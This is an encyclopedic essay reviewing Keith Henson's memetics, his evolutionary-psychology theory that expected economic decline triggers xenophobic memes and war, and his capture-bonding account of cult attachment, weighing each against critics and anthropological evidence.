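# Keith Henson on the evolutionary psychology of war, capture-bonding and AI futures

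## Memes, genes and the origins of Henson's theory

Keith Henson (born 1942) is an American electrical engineer who has written since the mid-1980s about how ideas spread and why some of them lead people to kill or to die. He studied at the University of Arizona, designed analog circuits and then ran his own company making computer interface equipment. In August 1975 he and Carolyn Henson incorporated the L5 Society to promote the physicist Gerard O'Neill's plan for space colonies. According to daviddarling.info's *L5 Society*, the founders had corresponded with O'Neill, who invited them to give a paper on closed, high-yield farming at his Princeton conference that year. The society's best-known campaign was against the Moon Treaty, a United Nations agreement on the resources of space. The National Space Society's index of the L5 newsletter lists Henson's "Bulletin from the Moon Treaty Front"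 from January 1980. In the 1980s he took up memetics, the study of ideas as things that get copied. He later argued over his theories on the mailing lists of the extropians, a loose movement of technological optimists interested in life extension, space and machine intelligence. A dispute with the Church of Scientology in the mid-1990s led him to study the psychology of cults.

This work led Henson to two hypotheses. The first is that people evolved to spread hostile ideas about outsiders, and then to fight, when their economic prospects turn bleak. The second is that people evolved to bond with their captors when taken captive. The war hypothesis combines a claim about ideas with a claim about genes. Henson was writing about ideas by 1985 and took about another decade to develop the genetic part.

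### How a meme spreads

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in his 1976 book *The Selfish Gene*. A meme is an idea, belief or practice that spreads by being copied from person to person, such as a tune, a catch-phrase or a way of making pots. Henson (1988), in *Memes, Meta-Memes and Politics*, added that an idea that never gets past the person who first thought of it is not a meme. Copying is imperfect and human attention is limited, so some variants become common while others vanish, which makes the comparison with genes tempting. Henson compared memes to the genes of a cold virus in an August 1987 article for the magazine *Analog*, which Vajk (1989) quotes at length in *Memetics; The Nascent Science of Ideas and Their Transmission*. Genes that make the sufferer sneeze reach new hosts and so become more common, as do beliefs that make the believer preach or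 write.

His best illustration is a prank he played himself. When he enrolled at the University of Arizona in 1960, the registration papers included a punch card for religion, which he guessed the university would pass on to local churches. He wrote "MYOB", for "mind your own business". The next semester he wrote "Druid". Old school friends copied him, and within a few semesters hundreds of students were doing it, with variations such as Reformed Druids, Orthodox Druids, Zen Druids and Latter Day Druids. Henson's informants in the administration told him that the fashion peaked in the late 1960s at about 20 percent of the student body. In the early 1970s the university dropped the question for four years. By the end of that time most of the students who knew the joke had left, and it died out.

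Henson read the episode as an epidemic. The number of Druids grew exponentially while many students had not yet heard the joke. It then levelled off, with each year's newcomers picking up the joke from older students, and the epidemic ended when the administration broke the chain of transmission. He also explained why the joke spread at this university. Students resented the paperwork (one card took half an hour to fill out), and calling oneself a Druid was a small, safe way to get back at those who demanded it. The figures rest on his memory and on campus gossip, and nobody measured the growth curve. The episode is still a good illustration, because the copying, the variation and the dependence on circumstances are easy to see, and because students gave up nothing by joining in.

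In *Postmortem on L5*, Henson (1989) tried the same tools on a larger case, the decline of his own society into a merger. He argued that O'Neill's space-colony idea became highly infectious once O'Neill combined it with solar power satellites, because the energy crisis of the 1970s gave people a practical reason to want the satellites. Cheaper oil and the end of federal funding for satellite studies removed that reason. The society then turned to supporting NASA's space station, a goal few members would work hard for, and began competing with an older organisation that already did that job. Henson suspected that the gloomy *Limits to Growth* forecasts had made a hopeful idea more attractive by contrast, though he admitted that he could not prove it.

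This is shrewd organisational history, but what memetics adds to it is less clear. A historian could tell the same story in terms of enthusiasm and funding. That same year Vajk, a physicist who had spoken for the L5 Society in its first year, set a reasonable standard, that a science must make predictions about matters its creators did not consider when devising it. Henson himself conceded that memetics was far from exact. He thought one could forecast the short-term course of an outbreak once it had begun, but not how long a susceptible population would go before an outbreak begins.

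Memetics has not met that standard since, and it is a marginal discipline. Its main periodical, the *Journal of Memetics*, ran from 1997 to 2005. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould called the idea a "meaningless metaphor". The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that people seldom copy a cultural item directly, but rebuild it from hints using what they already know, so ideas are not transmitted in the way genes are replicated. In *Sense and Nonsense*, Laland and Brown (2002) still treated memetics as one of five evolutionary approaches to human behaviour, alongside sociobiology, human behavioural ecology, evolutionary psychology and gene–culture coevolution. Most researchers on cultural evolution now work within gene–culture coevolution, which studies how genetic and cultural inheritance shape one another and does not require culture to come in discrete copied units. Susan Blackmore, in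 *Gene and Meme*, still defends the strong view that memes are a second replicator, selfish in the same sense as genes. Internet memes are now widely studied, but with little use of the evolutionary theory.

Dawkins was more cautious than many of his followers. In the notes to the 1989 edition, he wrote that his designs on human culture had been "modest almost to vanishing point" and that he was unsure whether culture could sustain a Darwinian process. Henson's later theory could hold even if much of this criticism is right. It requires that hostile beliefs pass between people and that people are more receptive to them at some times than at others, and neither condition depends on whether a belief is literally a replicator.

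### Memeoids and the missing explanation

Most memes help their carriers or at least do no harm, and Henson's usual examples were making shoes and keeping children out of the road. A few do enormous damage, and in 1985 he coined the word "memeoid" for people "taken over by a meme to the extent that their own survival becomes inconsequential". The word became known mainly because Dawkins cited it with approval in the second edition of *The Selfish Gene*. Glenn Grant credited it to Henson in his amateur *Memetics Lexicon* (1990) and distinguished the memeoid from the "membot", someone who devotes a whole life to spreading a meme without necessarily dying for it. Grant's examples of memeoids were kamikaze pilots, Shiite terrorists, followers of Jim Jones and "any military personnel". The last example shows how loosely the term can be used, since most soldiers care a great deal about surviving.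 The definition describes an extreme state of mind, which an outside observer usually has to infer from behaviour.

Henson returned to the Jones case. Jones began as a fairly conventional fundamentalist preacher, moved to a mixture of socialism, Maoism and private obsession, and took his followers to an isolated settlement in the Guyanese jungle, where he and about 900 others died in November 1978. In Henson's account, leader and followers passed ideas back and forth with almost no correction from outside, and the ideas grew stranger with each exchange, as a rumour does. He considered the mass starvation of the Xhosa in the 1850s and the Cambodian killings of the 1970s similar cases.

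It is puzzling that people are open to such beliefs, because natural selection should work against those who die for an idea or give up having children for it. Henson's usual example was the Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex. Dawkins had already described the conflict using priestly celibacy. A gene for celibacy would normally die out, but a meme for it might spread if unmarried priests had more time to influence their parishioners. Dawkins did not think people's susceptibility to such memes needed a special explanation. He argued that once brains can imitate, memes will evolve that exploit this capacity, whether or not imitation gave a genetic advantage. On that view, the appeal of harmful ideas is a side effect of being able to learn from others.

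In 1988 Henson gave much the same answer, but with more psychology. He wrote that humans cannot live without learning from one another, and that this made the origin of our susceptibility "fairly obvious". He added a mental mechanism he called the inference engine, drawing on Michael Gazzaniga's experiments with patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. Gazzaniga showed one patient's left hemisphere a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a snow scene, then asked him to choose matching cards. The right hand pointed to a chicken and the left hand to a shovel. The left hemisphere, which controls speech, had to explain the shovel without having seen the snow, and the patient immediately said that it was needed to clean out the chicken shed. Henson concluded that this part of the mind finds causes whether or not they exist, and probably cannot tell when it has too little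 information.

The experiment helps to explain why people accept bad explanations, but does much less to explain why they would die for one, or why whole populations take up murderous beliefs in some decades and ignore them in others. Henson had noticed the second problem. In the same 1988 article, he observed that Nazism and similar movements do well in economic chaos, "just as diseases flourish in an undernourished population", and mentioned that Nazi-related beliefs had appeared in the farm states of the American West during recent hard times. His later war theory developed from this idea, but at this stage it was an analogy without a mechanism. His remedies were correspondingly intellectual. He hoped that scientific method, tolerance and a wider knowledge of memetics would help people to judge the ideas they met.

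### The turn to evolutionary psychology

By the end of 1996 Henson no longer thought the answer so obvious. In *MEMETICS*, an essay forwarded to the extropians' mailing list that December, Henson (1996) wrote that his understanding of human vulnerability to destructive memes had been "stuck for many years" until evolutionary psychology let him make progress. Evolutionary psychologists study mental traits as products of natural selection, examining how each trait affected reproduction in the ancestral conditions where it evolved. Henson argued that people evolved to be acutely sensitive to their standing in the group, using the example of a hunter who brings home the first meat in six weeks. The hunter enjoys the attention everyone gives him, so he hunts again. The meat feeds his children, who inherit his taste for attention.

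The ancestral environment is the hunter-gatherer life in which selection is supposed to have shaped the trait. Henson pictured social primates living in small bands for several million years. He argued that a few thousand years of farming and cities have been too short to change human genes by much, so a trait can persist after it stops being useful. His example is vulnerability to addictive drugs, which act directly on the brain's reward chemistry. For most of prehistory, no one had access to drugs strong enough to make this vulnerability harmful. The reconstruction is necessarily indirect. Henson relied on the few remaining hunter-gatherer societies and on chimpanzees, and neither is a record of how human ancestors lived.

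His account of war also needs inclusive fitness, the measure of a gene's success that the biologist William Hamilton introduced in 1964. It counts the offspring of the gene's bearer and also the contribution made through relatives who carry copies. Hamilton's rule states when a gene for helping relatives will spread:

*rb > c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative carries the same gene by descent. For full siblings, *r* is one half, so a gene that leads a woman to have one fewer child spreads if her sister raises more than two extra children as a result. Henson's example in 1988 was the worker bee, whose work for the hive makes genetic sense because she shares DNA with the queen. In principle, a trait that gets some of its bearers killed can spread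 in the same way.

With these tools, Henson could give two answers to the question he had been stuck on. A harmful susceptibility might be a useful trait causing harm in new conditions, which is how he came to explain cults. Or it might have evolved because the behaviour that now looks insane once helped people's genes spread, which is how he came to explain war. The second answer is a much stronger claim than anything in Dawkins's chapter, and it needs its own evidence, not just a plausible story about why learning is useful.

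### From newsletters to journals

Henson's first articles on memes appeared in *L5 News* in September 1985 and June 1986. Two more followed in *Analog* and *Whole Earth Review* in 1987, and *Memes, Meta-Memes and Politics* circulated online from 1988. Robin Hanson, then at the California Institute of Technology, soon replied to the 1996 essay. In *MEMETICS*, Hanson (1996) found one idea with real content, the claim that cults exploit the human response to attention, and said that it needed a lot more work. Henson expanded the argument in *Sex, Drugs, and Cults*, published in *The Human Nature Review* in 2002.

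The war theory appeared on SL4, a mailing list about advanced artificial intelligence and other radical technologies. In *Evolutionary origin of wars*, posted on 27 March 2004, Henson (2004) wrote that the link between war and economics had been known for a very long time, but that, as far as he knew, no one had previously understood war's origin in evolutionary psychology. But Tooby and Cosmides (1988) had presented such an account sixteen years earlier, in *The Evolution of War and its Cognitive Foundations*, at a conference in Ann Arbor. They argued that fighting in coalitions evolved because it gave participants access to disputed resources that improved their reproduction and that they would otherwise have gone without. Henson added the role of memes and the proposal that an expected fall in living standards sets the process off.

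He published the full argument as "Evolutionary Psychology, Memes and the Origin of War" in the Summer 2006 issue of *Mankind Quarterly*. That August he posted "Support for an EP model of war" on SL4, citing archaeological findings from the Pacific island of Rapa as further evidence. He also wrote a short story, "The Clinic Seed—Africa", in which he applied his evolutionary psychology to the motives of an AI. In 2025 he and Arel Lucas, who had proposed the name "memetics" in the 1980s, published a paper on the evolution of war in the *Journal of Big History*.

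The choice of *Mankind Quarterly* needs explaining because the journal has a long association with race science, the attempt to give racial hierarchy a scientific basis. Undark's *Draper's Millions* says its first issue was widely condemned more than sixty years ago, and cites the psychologist William Tucker's description of the journal as written by racists for racists. *"Scientific" Racism Again?* (2007) discusses the journal as part of the post-war career of the botanist Reginald Gates, whose opposition to racial mixing made him something of a pariah in Britain and America. Hope Not Hate's *Read our full investigation about the Human Diversity Foundation* describes a more recent link. It says that Emil Kirkegaard, whom it calls a well-known scientific racist, has been involved with the journal for several years and now controls the successor to the Pioneer Fund, which long funded such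 work. Cornelissen (2024), in *A new 'race science' network is linked to a history of eugenics*, traces groups of this kind back to eugenics organisations active since the Second World War.

Publication in *Mankind Quarterly* is poor evidence that independent anthropologists or biologists checked Henson's argument and found it sound, and the mailing lists and magazines where he developed it had no such review either. This does not show that the argument is wrong. In the 2004 version, Henson attributes the same evolved response to humans in general and makes no appeal to racial differences. His claims about food shortage, hostile belief and the genetic benefit of fighting can be tested against what is known of foraging societies and actual wars.

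## How bleak prospects are supposed to lead to war

In Henson's theory of war, a hunter-gatherer tribe raises more children during a run of good years than its territory can feed in a bad one. Eventually the population outgrows the supply of game and berries, or bad weather reduces it, and people see hard times coming. They become readier to believe and repeat xenophobic memes, ideas that present another group as hateful, dangerous or less than human. As these memes spread, people become worse at judging danger, and eventually the tribe attacks its neighbours.

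Henson's account includes memes because hunger alone would not make a sensible person fight. In his March 2004 post, he argued that people with enough to eat do best, genetically, by raising children and keeping out of group fights, so selection gave them a bias towards caution that he calls rational. When food runs short, they must move or take someone else's land, and in a region already full of people there is nowhere to move. Fighting is still just as dangerous to the individual, but Henson argued that selection built brains that respond to hostile memes when times start to look bad, and that these memes override the caution. At the extreme, the memes turn people into memeoids. Henson expected such groups to be optimistic about their chances even against a more numerous enemy.

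Wallace (2006), in *Human Machinations*, quoted and then criticised the abstract that Henson had drafted for his *Mankind Quarterly* paper. According to the abstract, people retaliate when neighbours attack them, even without a build-up of hatred. An unprovoked attack requires many people to become willing to fight at about the same time, and Henson thought that xenophobic memes synchronise them. The theory therefore tries to explain who starts a war, and a well-fed people can still be drawn into one if they are attacked.

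Henson described the spread of these memes as an amplifier whose gain goes up or down with economic prospects. Suppose 100 people hold a hostile meme and each passes it on to an average of 0.9 others, who do the same. By the tenth round, only about 35 people pick it up. If each believer passes it on to 1.1 others instead, about 259 do. So a small change in receptiveness can determine whether a grievance dies away or becomes a war fever. Henson applied this to Ireland, where he thought economic growth had overtaken population growth, pushed the gain below one and put the IRA out of business. Wallace agreed that prosperity had helped reduce the violence, but replied that the IRA was still active, increasingly as a Mafia-style outfit, and suspected that ideas had mattered more than the economy. The gain also needs to be measured independently, for example by how readily people repeat hostile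 claims before and after a downturn, because inferring it from the amount of violence would be circular.

### Why an expected decline is enough

In Henson's theory, the trigger for war is looming privation, an expected fall in living standards that need not have arrived. Hunger alone would not explain war, because chronically poor peoples do not start most wars. Henson compared the effect to an old demonstration in which a person soaks one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in warm water. The first hand feels cold and the second feels hot. People likewise judge their prospects against what they are used to, so a gloomy outlook can set off the response that leads to war in a population that has been doing well and is nowhere near starving.

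Henson drew support from the social scientist James Davies, whose work he knew through Robert Cialdini's book *Influence*. Davies argued that revolutions are most likely when a period of improvement ends in a short, sharp reversal. People who have always been poor tend to accept their poverty as natural, but people who have experienced something better fight to keep it. His cases included the French, Russian and Egyptian revolutions, Dorr's Rebellion in nineteenth-century Rhode Island, the American Civil War and the urban riots of the 1960s.

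Davies's pattern fits the warm-water idea well but does not fully support Henson's argument. Nearly all the cases are uprisings against a people's own rulers, whereas Henson's mechanism is supposed to turn a group against outsiders. They are also cases in which violence broke out. To know whether a reversal makes violence likely, one would also have to count the reversals that people endured peacefully, and there must have been many.

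A correspondent objected to Henson that powerful nations start imperial wars. Henson asked which war he had in mind, and added that a response which evolved among hunter-gatherers need not be adaptive in a world so different from theirs. The second reply explains why a modern war might do its instigators no good, but not why a rich nation that expects to get richer would start one, since bleak prospects are supposed to trigger the mechanism. Wallace gave several counterexamples. Rome was among the wealthiest civilisations of its time when it destroyed Carthage and invaded Gaul, Spain was not short of money when it launched the Armada, and the German economy was booming in 1914. The only case he could think of that fitted was Weimar Germany, and he did not find that one simple either.

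Henson could say that people in some of these countries feared decline despite their wealth. That may be true of Germany in 1914, where many leaders feared Russia's growing strength. But some people are pessimistic before every war, so a historian who looks for gloom afterwards will find it. Wallace also points out that since the Stone Age, rulers have decided on war, and a downturn barely touches them. This is harder to answer. Perhaps rulers find a frightened public easier to lead into war, but then economic gloom only makes war easier, and the motive is something else. McDermott (2025) took a similar position in *An evolutionary perspective on the current wars*, that conflicts over resources matter but cannot explain every war by themselves.

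### What a war gene stands to gain

A gene that inclines people to fight can spread only if fighting leaves more copies of it than staying at home. The trade-off fits in one line. This is a simplified illustration and not Henson's own formula:

*p + (1 − p)f > s*

Here *p* is the chance of winning, *f* is the share of the tribe's gene copies that survive a defeat in captured women, and *s* is the share that survives if the tribe stays at home. For simplicity, the winners lose nobody. Women carry half the copies, so *f* is 0.5 if the winners kill every man and capture every woman.

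| Situation, with an even chance of winning | War | Staying home |
|---|---|---|
| Good times, women spared | 0.75 | 1 |
| Famine kills half, women spared | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Famine kills half, nobody spared | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Famine kills a quarter, women spared | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Famine kills a quarter, nobody spared | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first two rows illustrate Henson's theory that going to war is a foolish gamble in good times but a worthwhile one in a severe famine. The other rows show how much this depends on the victors sparing women, the evidence for which is covered under capture-bonding. If the victors spare nobody, going to war is only as good as enduring a famine that kills half the tribe, and worse than enduring a milder one.

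Wallace pressed this point, arguing that losing could mean the end of the whole tribe and that even in the Old Testament story where the Israelites kept captives, they kept only the virgin girls. Henson had cited the same passage to support his own view. When another correspondent objected in August 2004 that the girls were "not many surviving genes", Henson (2004), in *Re: Final draft of my philosophical platform now on line*, replied, "Better than none." That is true but does not settle whether war is better for the tribe's genes than famine. If the girls carry 15 percent of the tribe's gene copies, an even fight preserves an expected 0.575 of the copies, and war preserves more copies than famine only when famine would kill more than 42 percent of the tribe.

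The same correspondent had asked for a mathematical model, and Henson made one up on the spot. Two tribes of equal size face a shortage that only 75 percent of them can survive. People carry either gene A, for attack, or gene S, for starve, and each tribe acts according to which gene most of its members carry. If both tribes have an S majority, each loses a quarter of its people. If both have an A majority, the tribe with more A strikes first and wins 60 percent of the time. The winners take no losses, kill the losing tribe's men and absorb its women. This leaves three quarters of the combined population, as many as the land can feed.

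Henson gave the first attacker an A share of 0.60 and its opponent 0.55. The winning tribe counts in full and the losing tribe by half, so the expected share of A after the war is

*0.6 × (0.60 + 0.275)/1.5 + 0.4 × (0.30 + 0.55)/1.5*

He reported a total of 0.62 and commented that the A genes had crept up. But the second term should be 0.227, not 0.27, which makes the correct total 0.577. The average across the two tribes before the war was 0.575, so the A genes did increase, as he said, but by less than a fifth of a percentage point. When an A tribe meets an S tribe, his figures give a rise from 0.50 to about 0.503.

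He mentioned a stronger effect in passing. In this model, famine kills a quarter of the women and war kills none, so the tribes that fought have a third more mothers and recover faster. Similar reasoning may explain a much bolder number that appeared later. Saving the World's *What do we know about war as population control or predictable outcome* (2019) quotes an email in which a "Keith", almost certainly Henson given the argument, wrote that genes for going to war "were selected at close to 40% per generation" and should be nearly universal. An advantage of that size could apply only in generations that faced the choice between war and famine, and in 2004 Henson put such crises anywhere from a few years to a few generations apart. The extra mothers also have to raise their children with half as many men to hunt for them.

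The correspondent had also raised the possibility that war among foragers is like mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Henson asked what form cooperation could take without birth control or better technology. One answer is that groups could help each other when a shortage is local, since a neighbour with food this year may need some next year. This would not save anyone from a drought that covers the whole region, so the argument depends on how widespread ancestral famines usually were.

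### The man who stays behind

Henson's model leaves out free riders, the people most likely to undo it. It assumes that everyone in a tribe acts together and that the winners suffer no deaths, so carriers of A and S in the same tribe do equally well. In a real raid some attackers die. A man who hangs back avoids that risk, yet the tribe's survival helps his genes as much as a fighter's. He can also eat the captured food and perhaps father children with the captured women. Suppose a winning tribe has 60 men with gene A and 40 with gene S, and ten of the A men die in the fighting. The A share among the men falls from 60 to about 56 percent. If the women's share stays at 60 percent, the next generation starts about two points lower, a drop roughly ten times the rise in Henson's example.

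Tooby and Cosmides had centred their 1988 paper on this problem. They treated war as primarily a feat of cooperation and only secondarily one of aggression, and they thought so few animals wage it because cheats are hard to police. Elephant seals, for instance, do not gang up on a male who monopolises the females, even though they would often gain by it. Among vertebrates, Tooby and Cosmides knew of only two species, humans and common chimpanzees, in which coalitions of more than four fight one another.

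They named four conditions under which selection favours joining an attack:

- The coalition is certain to win.
- The risk of death falls on its members at random.
- The members share the gains fairly.
- The survivors take over the reproductive opportunities of the dead, so that none go to waste.

Under these conditions the death rate hardly matters. If three of ten men die and the other seven father all forty children that the ten men's wives will go on to bear, the average is still four for each man who set out. Nobody knows beforehand which three will die, so a gene for joining in does no worse on average, and anything the coalition wins is a gain. This no longer holds once the members can tell who will die. Tooby and Cosmides thought this was why troops panic and run when death looks certain for some of them.

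Someone has to enforce these conditions by punishing men who stay behind. Punishing also takes effort and carries risk, so men are tempted to leave it to others, just as they are with the fighting. Tooby and Cosmides suggested that men with many relatives in the group will do the punishing because they have more to gain from its success. They also pointed out that a threat takes little effort as long as nobody defies it, and that leaders can get others to do the enforcing. These are reasonable answers for small bands, and Henson could adopt them. Xenophobic memes might also help, if they make a shirker look like a traitor.

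But the two theories disagree about when people should want to fight. Henson expects desperate groups to attack even when outnumbered, while Tooby and Cosmides's theory implies that outnumbered groups should hold back. Tooby and Cosmides think the main inducement is confidence of victory, and they wrote that war "is not simply a response to resource scarcity". When food is plentiful and families can manage without a father's hunting, an attack on a weaker neighbour may bring large gains. Wallace vaguely remembered a study, possibly of the Yanomamo of the Amazon, in which the better-off raided more, and the suggested reason was much the same.

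Kinship supports Henson's version less than he supposed. He argued from inclusive fitness that although the warrior dies, his sisters and daughters carry copies of his genes into the victors' camp. But where neighbouring tribes exchange wives, some of his sisters already live with the enemy, and an attack kills their husbands and sons. Tooby and Cosmides cited the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon, who found that nobody tried to force villagers to attack places where they had close kin. Intermarriage also reduces the genetic differences that selection between tribes requires. If both tribes in Henson's model have an A share of 0.575, the share after the war is 0.575 whoever wins.

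None of this rules out the evolution of warlike traits. Khan (2008), in *War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery*, reported a population-genetic model by Laurent Lehmann and Marcus Feldman in which male belligerence raises the chance that a group tries to conquer another and bravery raises its chance of succeeding. Both traits carry a disadvantage for the men who have them, and the population is divided into local groups. BillK (2009), in *Really? and EP*, told Henson on the extropians' list that the model shows such traits may have evolved because war won territory and women. The model supports a genetic disposition to war better than Henson's improvised arithmetic does. But its traits are general, with no special tie to an approaching famine, and Lehmann said he did not think the study helped to explain wars between states.

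### Did humans adapt to war?

Whether ancestral humans fought often enough for selection to act is a separate, ill-tempered dispute. Henson thought it "likely, though not certain" that war goes back to the split between the human and chimpanzee lines, citing Jane Goodall's observation that chimpanzees wipe out neighbouring communities. Glowacki (2024), in *The controversial origins of war and peace*, reviewed this argument using a definition of war broad enough to cover apes, namely coalitions killing members of other groups. Observers have never reported such killings among bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, although 35 percent of encounters between bonobo groups at one site involved physical aggression. Lethal attacks by chimpanzees are more common in eastern Africa than at the Taï site in the west. Glowacki considered inferences from the common ancestor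 tenuous because it lived six to nine million years ago and may have resembled neither ape.

He still concluded that small-scale war, like cooperation between groups, is older than farming and probably as old as *Homo sapiens*. The archaeological evidence is open to dispute. Scientific American's *New Study of Prehistoric Skeletons Undermines Claim That War Has Deep Evolutionary Roots* presented an analysis of ancient remains by Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli as strong evidence that war is recent. *The Origins of War* (2024), a survey of finds from around the world, supports neither relentless prehistoric war nor an unbroken peace. Old skeletons are scarce and many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone, so a lack of evidence for early war is a weaker argument against it than it first appears. In 2025 the debate turned to mobile hunter-gatherers, whose way of life is the closest modern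 match to the ancestral environment. Boston University's *READ* announced Glowacki's reply to the anthropologist Douglas Fry, a leading advocate of the view that war is recent, under a title that claims "robust evidence" that such people took part in war.

If war was a regular feature of the past, people today should be good at sizing up a hostile group. Bartusevičius, Amini Hajibashi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evidence from over 30 studies suggests the existence of evolved adaptations*, running 25 exploratory experiments with about 5,000 US residents, then seven preregistered studies with probability samples totalling about 12,000. The researchers flashed up schematic coalitions and measured how fast people noticed them, how well they counted them and how formidable they judged them to be. The confirmatory studies supported 11 of 14 hypotheses. Men counted faster and more accurately,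 while women and physically less formidable participants overestimated the numbers.

Unlike most researchers on this question, the researchers used large samples and fixed their predictions in advance. However, all the participants lived in one modern country, and the ability to count opponents could have origins other than war, although the researchers tested several alternatives. The findings fit Tooby and Cosmides's emphasis on relative numbers particularly well. They bear on the last step in Henson's causal chain, the readiness to fight as a group, but do not test his proposed trigger, bleak prospects.

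### Does expected scarcity start wars?

The cross-cultural record does not support the archaeologist Steven LeBlanc's argument that people always outgrow their environment and that war inevitably follows. According to Scientific American's *Margaret Mead's war theory kicks butt of neo-Darwinian and Malthusian models*, analyses of more than 300 societies in an ethnographic database at Yale found no clear link between war and chronic scarcity. The archaeologist Lawrence Keeley likewise judged the correlation between war and population pressure to be very complex, very weak or both.

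This weakens the first step of Henson's chain, in which population growth leads to crisis, more than it weakens his trigger for war. People who are always short of food have no decline to anticipate, so on the warm-water principle they should not be especially warlike. Testing his theory requires a study of feared scarcity, and Carol and Melvin Ember came close to this in 1992. They compared 186 mostly preindustrial societies and found that a history of unpredictable natural disasters strongly predicted more frequent war, while chronic scarcity did not. They took this to mean that people fight because they fear future shortages, and seize resources to protect themselves against disasters they cannot foresee.

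This is the best evidence for Henson's theory, and it came from anthropologists working independently of him, but it is still a correlation across societies. The Embers inferred fear from past disasters and did not measure what people expected in the year they went to war. Henson's behavioural switch also implies that a society stays peaceful until its prospects worsen, which is different from fighting constantly because disaster might strike at any time.

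The meme step has the least support. The Embers found that societies which teach children to mistrust others have somewhat more war, and this is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring hostile belief. But such teaching is a lasting habit, while Henson's theory requires hostile talk that increases when the outlook worsens and subsides when it improves. A proper test would follow the same communities over time, recording what they expected, what they said about their neighbours and when they attacked, to see whether changes occurred in that order. If the hostile talk appeared only after the fighting had begun, it would look more like a justification for war than a cause of it.

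## Capture-bonding and the pull of cults

Henson hypothesized that humans evolved a tendency to become attached to their captors, which he called capture-bonding. Like his case for war genes, the hypothesis depends on victors sparing women. He argued that raiders often killed the men of an enemy tribe and carried off the women. A captive who kept fighting her captors or trying to escape was likely to die or leave few children, while one who became attached to them was more likely to live and raise a family among them. The genes behind such attachments spread over many generations, and because sons inherit them as well as daughters, almost everyone should now have some of the tendency.

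Henson explained capture-bonding in *Sex, Drugs, and Cults*, which an archived copy of Wikipedia's *Capture-bonding* quotes at length. He thought selection favoured people who could drop their old emotional ties after capture and form new ones at a moderate pace. A woman who changed sides too quickly might miss a rescue by her own people, and one who held out too long would make her captors impatient. He believed this had gone on for a million years or more. He wrote that in some tribes almost everyone has an ancestor, usually a woman, whom raiders took by force within the last few generations. He put the capture rate in some tribes at perhaps one woman in ten.

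Henson credited the idea to John Tooby, co-author of the 1988 paper on coalitions and war. According to Wikipedia, which cites Tooby's collaborator Leda Cosmides, Tooby thought of it as a graduate student in the early 1980s but did not publish it. Henson reached the same conclusion independently about 15 years later.

### Attention as a drug

The 2002 paper described two mechanisms, capture-bonding and attention-reward. Attention-reward is the pleasure of being noticed and esteemed, which Henson later adapted into the motive of a fictional AI. The idea grew out of his 1996 essay, in which a hunter enjoys the tribe's attention and so hunts again. Henson added in the essay that conditioning shifts some of the pleasure forward to the hunt itself, and that drugs give the pleasure without the hunt or the attention.

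Henson argued that cults give recruits the kind of attention people normally earn through achievement. His examples were "love bombing", the intense friendliness that members of the Unification Church showed to newcomers, and Scientology's auditing, a form of one-to-one counselling. Recruits feel that their status has risen, although nothing has improved outside the group. Henson compared the results to addiction, because both cult members and addicts empty their bank accounts, neglect their children and lose interest in everything else.

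Robin Hanson asked why more institutions don't use focused attention, without the destructive behaviour, if it is so powerful. Henson suspected that the reason was economic. Attention takes up another person's time, so advertisers and telemarketers use cheaper imitations. This would explain why the groups that use attention most heavily have plenty of unpaid members. But another participant, Anders Sandberg, said that the technique was very common, and that his own psychology professor had used it on a class with almost chilling success. If so, attention alone cannot explain why a few groups take over people's lives. It also fails to win over most people. When the sociologist Eileen Barker followed people who attended Unification Church workshops in the London area in 1979, she found that about nine in ten did not join.

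Henson used the two mechanisms together to explain cult recruitment. Attention makes the group attractive, and capture-bonding explains why a recruit gives up family and friends for people who were strangers a few months earlier. The capture-bonding explanation is weaker, since most recruits join freely and can leave. Jim Jones's followers in Guyana were much closer to being captives, surrounded by armed guards and jungle, but most had joined him years before in the United States.

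### From Patty Hearst to fraternity hazing

Henson applied capture-bonding well beyond tribal raids. In his theory, the response begins when captors have the power to kill the victim, her own people are dead or out of reach, and she cannot escape.

The kidnapping of the newspaper heiress Patty Hearst in 1974 comes close to this. Persaud and Bruggen (2013) describe in *Women held for 30 years in slavery* how her captors kept her blindfolded in closets, raped her repeatedly, threatened to kill her and allowed her two baths in two months. She eventually asked to join them and took part in a bank robbery. Even Henson's best modern case was partly a matter of calculation, since Hearst later said that she had consciously decided to do whatever it took to survive. She also said that something she did not understand had drawn her on.

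Some of the conditions that trigger capture-bonding also occur in abusive relationships, where a violent man may threaten his partner's life and cut her off from her friends. Henson thought such women were stuck repeating a sequence that captives in the past went through only once. But a woman usually loves her partner before he first hits her, so her attachment can be explained without capture-bonding.

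Military training and fraternity hazing have very little in common with capture. Henson described basic training as a mild trauma intended to produce a bond, and he suspected that colleges struggle to stamp out hazing because students know by instinct how to make captives bond. But volunteer soldiers and students who undergo hazing have asked to join, and they know roughly when the ordeal will end. A simpler explanation for the bond is that people tend to value what they have suffered for, even when nobody has captured them. In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills had some women go through an embarrassing initiation before they could join a discussion group. These women rated a dull discussion more highly than women who had had a mild initiation or none.

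Henson explained the milder cases, along with sexual bondage, by saying they partially activate the trait. This makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, because any unpleasant experience followed by loyalty can count as a weak form of capture.

### How often did raiders take women?

The best-known figures on abduction come from anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's work among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. Wikipedia quotes him as finding that 17 percent of women in lowland villages had been abducted, against 11.7 percent in the highlands. Both figures are above Henson's one in ten. Chagnon also found that other people killed about 30 percent of Yanomamö men but only about 5 percent of women, according to *The survival skills of Helena Valero*, which fits the claim that raiders spared women. Among the Jivaro peoples, further west, traveller Fritz Up de Graff reported that war parties often aimed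 to wipe out the enemy, including women and children. They still took many prisoners, and a woman who fought back or refused to go with the victors risked being killed like the men.

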